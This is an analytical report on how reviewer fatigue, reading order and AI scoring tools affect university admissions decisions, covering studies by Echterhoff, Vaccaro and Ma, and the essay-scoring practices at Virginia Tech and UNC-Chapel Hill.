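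The researchers expected tired nurses to fall back on their most common rating, and to play safe by rating cases as more urgent. A journal accepted the plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the comparison with the most interesting result. In every main test, the data were over 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. A pilot with 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses had also favoured no effect.

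Other research does report fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including one of 605,835 financial forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that most earlier studies searched existing data for patterns without first specifying a prediction. Almost any change during the day can then count as fatigue, whether judges refuse more requests or doctors prescribe more drugs.

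The review has no category for university admissions, and the Swedish results do not rule out a weaker effect or one limited to certain kinds of work. Reading essays for six hours may be more tiring than taking a series of calls. But a university has no good reason to assume its reviewers' judgement gets worse over the day unless it has checked.

### What a prompt would record and show

The software that displays the files can easily record most of the information a prompt needs, such as when a reviewer opens and closes each file, which documents they look at, and what score they give. A rule then compares this record with a threshold. The examples below include reordering the queue, which changes what the reviewer reads next without displaying a message.

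| Intervention | Possible trigger | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to rest | 90 minutes of reading without a break | "You have been reading for 90 minutes. Do you want to stop after this file?" |
| Reminder to open part of the file | A score entered before the reviewer has opened both letters | "You have not opened the second letter." |
| Reordered queue | Several weak files in a row, according to a model | A stronger file next, with no message |

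Reading speed alone is a poor trigger for a pacing prompt. A reviewer may finish quickly because the case is clear, or take a long time because they are reading carefully or have taken a phone call. Long times are especially ambiguous for reviewers like those Liu and colleagues interviewed, who fitted applications in between other tasks.

A run of similar scores is also hard to interpret. If a reviewer gives 80 percent of files a low score and the files are in random order, any ten consecutive files will all receive low scores about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). A prompt after ten low scores would therefore often interrupt someone who had judged every file correctly. The software also could not determine which way the reviewer needed to adjust. Liu and colleagues note that the first applications a reviewer reads and the most recent ones can influence the next decision in the same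 direction or in opposite directions.

The wording of a pacing prompt could even cause the problem it is meant to solve. If Simonsohn and Gino are right, interviewers mark down a strong applicant because they are keeping count of the day's high scores. A message such as "You have given four high scores in a row" would give reviewers that count. Hiding the day's scores and showing the reviewer's scores for the whole season would be safer, because four strong files in a row would hardly stand out.

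The reminder about unopened documents is the best justified of the three because the software can detect whether a reviewer has opened a document, so the reminder does not depend on any theory of fatigue. At the University of Texas, such a reminder could have prompted reviewers doing a quick check to open the statement of purpose, which GRADE ignored. The software cannot detect whether the reviewer read the document, though, and someone in a hurry could open and close it just to clear the message.

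### Modelling the effect of earlier decisions

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, tried to correct for the influence of earlier decisions on later ones, which they call anchoring. They used 26,174 ratings that 117 reviewers had given applicants to a graduate programme at a large US university. Reviewers scored applicants from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a 2 or 3 as a vote to admit. They treated the committee's final decisions as correct.

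They then trained a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two classes, to predict those final decisions. The model had no information about reading order, so the order could not influence it. The more files a reviewer had read since last voting to admit someone, the less clearly the model supported the reviewer's next decision. Echterhoff and colleagues took this as a sign of anchoring, and estimated the probability that a reviewer was anchored as:

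*p* = 1 − λe^(−λ*x*)

Here *x* is the number of decisions since the last vote to admit, and λ is a number fitted to the data. If λ were 0.5, the probability would be 50 percent when *x* is 0, 82 percent when *x* is 2, and over 99 percent when *x* is 10. The software then made a random draw with this probability to decide whether to class the reviewer as anchored. If the reviewer was classed as anchored and the model favoured admission, the software changed a vote to reject into a vote to admit. The published formula never makes the opposite change.

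The correction increased agreement with the committee by about 2 percent. Agreement rose from 90 to 97 percent for applicants the committee admitted and stayed at 84 percent for those it rejected.

This is weak evidence that the method corrected anchoring. The model alone matched 98 percent of the committee's admissions and 99 percent of its rejections, so replacing some of the reviewers' votes with its predictions would probably increase agreement with the committee even if nobody was anchored. A better test would compare the correction with replacing the same number of votes at random. The committee had also used the reviewers' recommendations, so its decisions were not an independent standard, as Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

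There is also a problem with their measure of anchoring, which is the correlation between the current vote and the number of decisions since the last vote to admit. The correlation was −0.25 before the correction and −0.24 after it, so longer runs of rejections tended to precede another rejection. This is the opposite of their opening example, in which a borderline applicant benefits from following weak ones. Differences in strictness could also produce the correlation, because a strict reviewer has longer runs of rejections and is more likely to reject the next applicant. Reviewers were also free to choose their own reading order, and some may have grouped similar files together.

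#### Reordering the queue

Echterhoff and colleagues considered it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they tested reordering on product reviews. In their online studies, 90 people read reviews and said whether each product interested them. A neural network tracked each person's decisions and estimated how much earlier decisions were influencing later ones. Another program, trained by trial and error, used that estimate to choose the next review.

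This ordering raised agreement with the product's original rating by 7 percent compared with a random order. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised it by 3 percent. However, the original rating came from the person who wrote the review, and a reader can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else loved. Greater agreement with the writer is therefore a doubtful sign of better judgement.

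Reordering has another drawback in admissions, because it requires a model to assess every applicant before a person does. A reviewer who noticed that strong and weak files alternated could guess the model's assessment of a file from its place in the queue before reading it.

Echterhoff and colleagues also suggest using their probability of anchoring to flag files for another reading, by the same reviewer or someone else. People would still make the decision, but the researchers have not tested whether the flags introduce new biases. They warn that a message about anchoring could influence a reviewer's judgement.

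### The costs of prompting

Reviewers may soon ignore prompts that appear often and rarely reveal a mistake. A university could measure this by recording how often reviewers open a document, change a score or take a break after a prompt. If they almost never do, the university should remove the prompt or show it less often.

Prompts also take time. At UCLA, where reviewers do about 290,000 reads a season, a prompt that added two minutes to one read in ten would take about 970 hours. That might be worthwhile if it helped reviewers catch documents they had missed. If the prompt was based on a fatigue effect that did not exist, reviewers could better use those hours to discuss close cases. A suggestion to take a break is easier to justify, because most people benefit from breaks even if their judgement is unaffected.

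Managers could also use the records needed for prompts to monitor staff. They could see how long each reviewer spent on every file, rank reviewers by speed, or question anyone who took too many breaks. Reviewers who feared this might leave a file open while they did something else, which would make the records less accurate. A university could reduce the risk by showing each record only to the reviewer and deleting it at the end of the season, though managers would then have less information to check whether the prompts worked.

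### Remedies that need no machine learning

A random reading order takes little effort to set up and needs no prediction about any applicant. It prevents applicants from being at a disadvantage every time because of their surname or school, although one file can still influence the next. If two reviewers each have a separate random order, an applicant is unlikely to get an unfavourable place with both. For example, if one place in ten is unfavourable, the chance is 1 in 100. A university that assigns reviewers to regions, as Berkeley did for some international applicants, can shuffle the files within each region.

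The case for daily caps is less clear. If long days make reviewers careless, a limit of 30 files might help. But if reviewers try to balance their scores within each day, smaller daily sets could make that problem worse, because three strong applicants stand out more among five than among 30. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges, and an admissions office could introduce them for reviewers without setting such a strict limit or recording anyone's reading time.

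Universities can also check for inconsistency by having reviewers reread a sample of files. A UCLA reviewer with about 970 files could reread 20 on another day, without seeing the earlier scores, which would add about 2 percent to the work. If scores from the end of the day changed more than scores from the start, the university would have evidence of a problem among its own reviewers. This check would work whether the cause was fatigue, balancing or something else that varied with the time of day.

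The blind test files that UC already sends its reviewers could provide a better check. A university could give half its reviewers a test file after several strong applications and the other half the same file after several weak ones, then compare the average scores. The applications before it could also be test files, so that the experiment did not affect real applicants. With 150 reviewers in each half, one test file would probably be too few to detect an effect as small as the one Simonsohn and Gino found, but ten might be enough. If an effect appeared, the university could repeat the test, show prompts to a random half of the reviewers, and see whether the effect was smaller for them.

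## A model as second reader, and what reviewers do when it disagrees

Having two people read every file protects applicants from a single careless or unusually strict reviewer, but it doubles the reading. A university can save much of that time by using a model as the second reader. The model scores the same material separately, and a large difference between the two scores prompts another look. Virginia Tech has scored application essays this way since autumn 2025. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used software to score essays for several years, then stopped.

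### Virginia Tech's essay scores

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people used to score each one on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the process Virginia Tech (2025) announced, one person and a large language model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the model was trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. A research team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, developed the model over three years.

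Virginia Tech has replaced one of two human scores with a model's score, although its *FAQs* (2025) describe the model as "designed to confirm, not replace" the human reader's score. Admissions staff still make all the decisions.

Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrollment at Virginia Tech, said the model would save at least 8,000 hours, based on the previous year's applications and an average reading time of two minutes per essay. At that speed, 250,000 essays would take 8,333 hours to read, which fits his estimate. But 57,622 applicants with four essays each would submit about 230,000 essays, which would take about 7,700 hours, slightly less than he estimated.

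Both figures also leave out the time the second person spends on essays where the scores differ. If a fifth of the essays needed another reading, that would take about 1,500 hours and reduce the saving to 6,100. The old process needed some extra readings too, which would offset part of those 1,500 hours. Even 6,100 hours is about 30 hours for each of the university's 200 essay readers. Espinoza also expected applicants to get decisions a month earlier.

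### Mistakes that the reader and the model share

The two-point rule can catch a reader's mistake that the model doesn't share, such as missing a paragraph and giving a 5 to an essay that the model scores at 9. But if both give a 10 to a polished essay with little substance, nobody reads it again.

How often this happens depends on how similar the reader's and the model's mistakes are. If each badly misjudged one essay in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would misjudge about one essay in a hundred, or 2,300 of the 230,000. Some of those would still trigger a check because one score was too high and the other too low. But if the model repeated half of the reader's mistakes, 11,500 badly scored essays would go unchecked. A model trained on earlier readers' scores is likely to share some of their preferences.

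Two human readers can share preferences as well, especially after the same training, but 200 readers do not all have the same blind spots. Espinoza praised the model because it doesn't get tired or have a bad day, but its blind spots are also the same for every essay.

The rule can miss smaller errors. If a model scored some applicants two points too low on every essay and the readers scored those essays correctly, the difference would never trigger a check. The harm would depend on how the university combines the two scores, which it did not explain in its announcement. It also did not say whether the second person sees the earlier scores, which could influence their judgement.

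A university could look for shared mistakes by having a second person read a random sample of essays on which the reader and the model agreed. At Virginia Tech, checking 2 percent of all essays this way would take about 150 hours. The second person should not know the earlier scores.

Virginia Tech said that its researchers had tested the model for accuracy and fairness and that it would keep evaluating outcomes. It does not appear to have published figures from those tests or from the first admissions cycle. The most useful figures would show how often the scores differed by more than two points, which score the second person usually supported, and whether large differences were more common for some groups of applicants.

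Several other universities have told Espinoza that they are considering similar software but want to see how people react to his. The University of Southern California, which received 83,500 applications in its last cycle, still relies on human readers, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### UNC-Chapel Hill's writing scores

UNC-Chapel Hill began much earlier and told applicants less. In February 2018 it ran a pilot with Measurement Incorporated, whose Project Essay Grade software scores writing. The company proposed using the software either as "a second reader" or to judge only writing quality while staff assessed everything else. After another pilot in March 2019, the university adopted a version that scored essays from 1 to 4, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025).

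The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) explains that the software learns how features of past essays relate to the scores human graders gave them, and uses this to predict a new essay's score. UNC trained it on scores from its strongest evaluators. According to the university's guidelines for reviewers, the score reflected vocabulary, sentence structure, grammar, punctuation and length, among other things.

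Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, said the software let reviewers concentrate on what applicants had to say. She also said it scored more consistently than people and that reviewers could override it. The university said reviewers read every essay and did not use the score to eliminate applicants in an initial round. It budgeted up to $53,000 for the service in the 2024–25 cycle, or about 73 cents per application if it received about 73,000, as it had a year earlier.

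Virginia Tech's rule automatically sends an essay to a second person when the scores are far apart. UNC's reviewers had to notice a doubtful score and decide to override it. The score appeared on their review screen, so they could see it before reading the essay.

#### Disclosure and backlash

The student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, revealed the practice in January 2025. According to its article *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025), one former student had learned about the scores in 2020 when he used his legal right to see his admissions file. The university's press office told the paper that the university had no legal obligation to read application essays, but that staff read all three that each applicant submitted.

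Applicants, parents and students responded with what Gecker calls a barrage of negative feedback. In *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025), The Daily Tar Heel's editorial board treated the scoring as further proof that the university and its trustees could not be trusted. The university then added a statement about AI to its admissions website.

Anika Singh, a high-school senior, learned about the software only after UNC had accepted her, and told The Daily Tar Heel that she had mixed feelings about her acceptance. She wanted the university to be more open, but thought the software could be useful if it treated applicants fairly.

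It is hard to tell how much the scores mattered. Feldman doubted that a decision would ever depend on the score alone. But the documents that The Daily Tar Heel obtained include presentations from January 2023, when the admissions office needed to move 700 North Carolina residents from "admit" to the waitlist or rejection, and another 450 from the waitlist to rejection, to meet its targets. Reviewers were told in the presentations to pay attention to the automated essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when changing these provisional decisions.

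Feldman's statement could still be accurate, since reviewers had other information to consider. But when an office has to move down 700 people out of a large group of similar applicants, even a minor score can change the outcome for some of them.

#### Why the university stopped

UNC later stopped scoring essays automatically. A spokesperson told the student newspaper that "the widespread use of AI-assisted writing tools" had made the ratings less useful, according to CNN's November 2026 article *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble*. The university did not attribute the change to the backlash, though the backlash may have made the decision easier.

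A score for grammar and style helps reviewers only if applicants get different scores. If a quarter of applicants received each score from 1 to 4, two random applicants would have different scores 75 percent of the time. If many applicants had software polish their essays, so that 80 percent scored 4, 10 percent scored 3, 5 percent scored 2, and 5 percent scored 1, two random applicants would have different scores only about 35 percent of the time. A high score would also be weaker evidence of how well the applicant writes without help.

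This problem affects human scoring too. Duke University stopped giving essays numerical ratings in 2024, though it still considers them. Its admissions dean cited generative AI and admissions consultants as the reasons, according to The Duke Chronicle (2024). WSB-TV's *Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise* reports that UNC is among the selective universities that have dropped their supplemental essays. Georgia Tech has done the same, and its admissions director said that AI was part of the reason, along with the large amount of online advice about what to write.

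Virginia Tech's model could have the same problem. If applicants use AI to write the kind of essay the rubric rewards, the reader and the model may agree more often even though the essays reveal less about the applicants. The university should therefore not treat a falling disagreement rate as proof that the scores are improving.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer who sees a model's score can accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. Researchers call the second under-reliance, and one cause is a general dislike of automation. Under-reliance can lead to worse admissions decisions because a formula often predicts students' grades better than an expert does.

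When every case has a correct answer, overruling the model improves the results only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases they overrule. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants and a reviewer overrules it on 100 of them. If the reviewer is right in 70 of those cases, the number of correct decisions rises to 840. If the reviewer is right in only 40, it falls to 780.

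That is hard because most of the model's decisions are correct. A reviewer who reversed 100 decisions at random would correct about 20 mistakes and create 80 new ones, leaving 740 right. To do better, the reviewer has to recognise when the model is likely to be wrong.

The best reason to overrule a model is a relevant fact that was missing from its input. For example, reviewers at the University of Texas could see publications that GRADE did not use. A feeling that an applicant's grades deserve more weight is a weaker reason, because the model has already used the grades. If the reviewer is looking for something the model does not predict, overruling it may lower measured accuracy without being a mistake.

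### Do people decide better with a model's advice?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did a similar analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

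They compared results on different tasks by dividing the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.5 therefore means a gap of half a standard deviation, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
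| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In both, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI.

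Which comparison matters to a university depends on whether it would let a formula decide. If it would, the second row of the table is a reason to do so, at least when the formula is more accurate than its reviewers and only accuracy matters. If it has ruled that out because applicants deserve a reason for the decision or consideration by a person, it needs to know whether reviewers do better with advice than alone. The first row suggests that they often do.

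Neither analysis settles the matter for admissions. The experiments covered very different tasks, and their results varied widely. They also needed a measurable standard of good performance, which admissions committees often lack. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

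#### Explanations and divided work

The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation of the AI's advice, or its level of confidence, made no reliable difference. In the 2026 analysis, people using AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. Generative AI may produce more useful explanations, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

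Dividing the work between a person and an AI looks more promising. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this association does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

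At UNC, software scored the writing and people assessed the content. The software's scores became less informative once applicants could also get software help with their writing, though dividing the work this way may be sensible in principle. At Virginia Tech, a person and a model do the same task separately, and a rule determines when another person joins in. Few of the experiments tested a similar arrangement, so their average results are a poor guide to how well it works.

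### Discussing applicants with an AI

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use a model's advice better when they can argue with it. The 174 participants, recruited online, had all been admitted to a US graduate programme. Each predicted the admission decisions on four invented applicants, and the analysis covered the 153 participants who passed attention checks. One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, saw a model's recommendation and how much each attribute contributed to it, and made a final decision.

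Participants in the third group first used sliders to show how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chance of admission. The software then displayed the admissions model's estimates next to theirs and started a chat about the largest differences. A separate language model, GPT-3.5, generated the chat messages using the admissions model's figures.

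The AI could also change its mind. It calculated its new opinion of an attribute as:

*new opinion* = [(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *A* is the AI's estimate, *H* is the participant's, *U* is the AI's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and *S* is the strength of the participant's argument, also from 0 to 1. For example, the AI might estimate that an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 6 percentage points, while the participant thinks they raise it by 10. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.3, the AI's estimate moves from −6 to about −0.7. If *S* is 0.6 instead, it moves from −6 to +2.

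GPT-3.5 rated the arguments, so a participant who wrote persuasively could change the AI's opinion more than one who was right but wrote badly. Of the 48 participants in this group, 11 thought the AI changed its opinion too much, and 13 were unsure why or how it changed.

#### Results

| Measure | Recommendation with explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
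| Wrong decision when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong decision when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Discussion improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, or 0.3 more correct decisions per person over four applicants. The improvement came from resisting the AI's bad advice. When the AI was right, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Neither group's accuracy differed reliably from that of people working alone, who took a median of 23 seconds.

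The figures for wrong decisions measure automation bias imprecisely because they include people who had chosen a wrong answer before they saw the AI's and did not change it. The switching rates are better evidence that discussion made people less willing to follow the AI.

This helped partly because Ma and colleagues had chosen applicants for whom the model was right only about half the time, although it was 80 percent accurate on its full set of test cases. If the error rates in the table stayed the same but the model were right 90 percent of the time, the discussion group would be right about 66 percent of the time and the explanation group about 67 percent. The advantage of discussion would disappear, and both groups would do much worse than the model. People might behave differently with easier applicants and a better model, so this calculation only illustrates how much the result depends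 on the choice of cases.

The experiment also cannot show which part of the process helped. The discussion group rated every attribute separately and spent seven times as long on each decision. They might have done equally well with the sliders and the extra time but no conversation.

Discussion did help some participants notice bias. The model raised an applicant's chance by 11 percentage points if they were from the US and lowered it by 4 points if they were from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 participants identified biases in the AI's opinions, and some asked it why an applicant's country should matter. The other 33 did not identify any, even though the software showed how much each attribute contributed.

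Participants in the explanation group trusted the AI more than those in the discussion group, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were more confident in their decisions than people who worked alone, but no more accurate. A university that asked reviewers only whether a model's advice made them more confident could easily mistake that confidence for better judgement.

The participants were not admissions reviewers, and the applicants appear to come from the set that Cheng and colleagues invented for their study of explanations. A decision counted as "correct" if it matched how the researchers had sorted those applicants. Ma and colleagues stress that their results are exploratory and may not apply to real admissions decisions.

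The time such discussions take would also limit where universities could use them. The discussion group took about 200 seconds more per decision than the explanation group. That would add about 35 hours a year for a programme like the one in the workshop, which has about 315 applications and two readers for each. It would add more than 16,000 hours at UCLA, which has 290,000 reads. A large university could save discussion for files on which the reviewer and the model disagree, as Virginia Tech does with its second reader.

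### Showing the score before or after the reviewer's own rating

A model's score can have less influence on reviewers who have already scored the application themselves. Ma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI when they had to make a prediction before seeing its advice. Predicting first can reduce automation bias, but it may also make people hold on to a wrong first answer and ignore good advice.

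People who rate first can still defer to the model. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, both groups that received advice made their own judgement first, yet the explanation group switched to the AI's answer in about half of the disagreements. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it does not show how much worse that would have been.

The order matters especially for a rule like Virginia Tech's. If a reader would score an essay at 8 and the model scores it at 5, the three-point difference brings in a second person. But if the reader sees the 5 first and lowers their own score by one point, to 7, the difference is only two points and no second person checks the essay.

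The same problem would arise if readers could revise their scores after seeing the model's and the rule used the revised score. In the explanation group, people typically moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. A reader who did this would go from 8 to 6.5, again close enough to the model's score to avoid a check. The software should therefore save the reader's first score and use it to decide whether a second person reads the essay, even if the reader can revise their score later.

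Keeping the reviewer's first score also lets a university check whether the model's advice helps. It could take 200 files on which reviewers changed their rating after seeing the model's, and ask experienced colleagues to rate them without seeing earlier scores. If the colleagues' ratings were closer to the revised rating in 120 files and to the original in 80, the advice would have improved more ratings than it harmed, at least by the colleagues' standard. If the numbers were reversed, reviewers would do better to keep their own scores and let another person resolve disagreements with the model.
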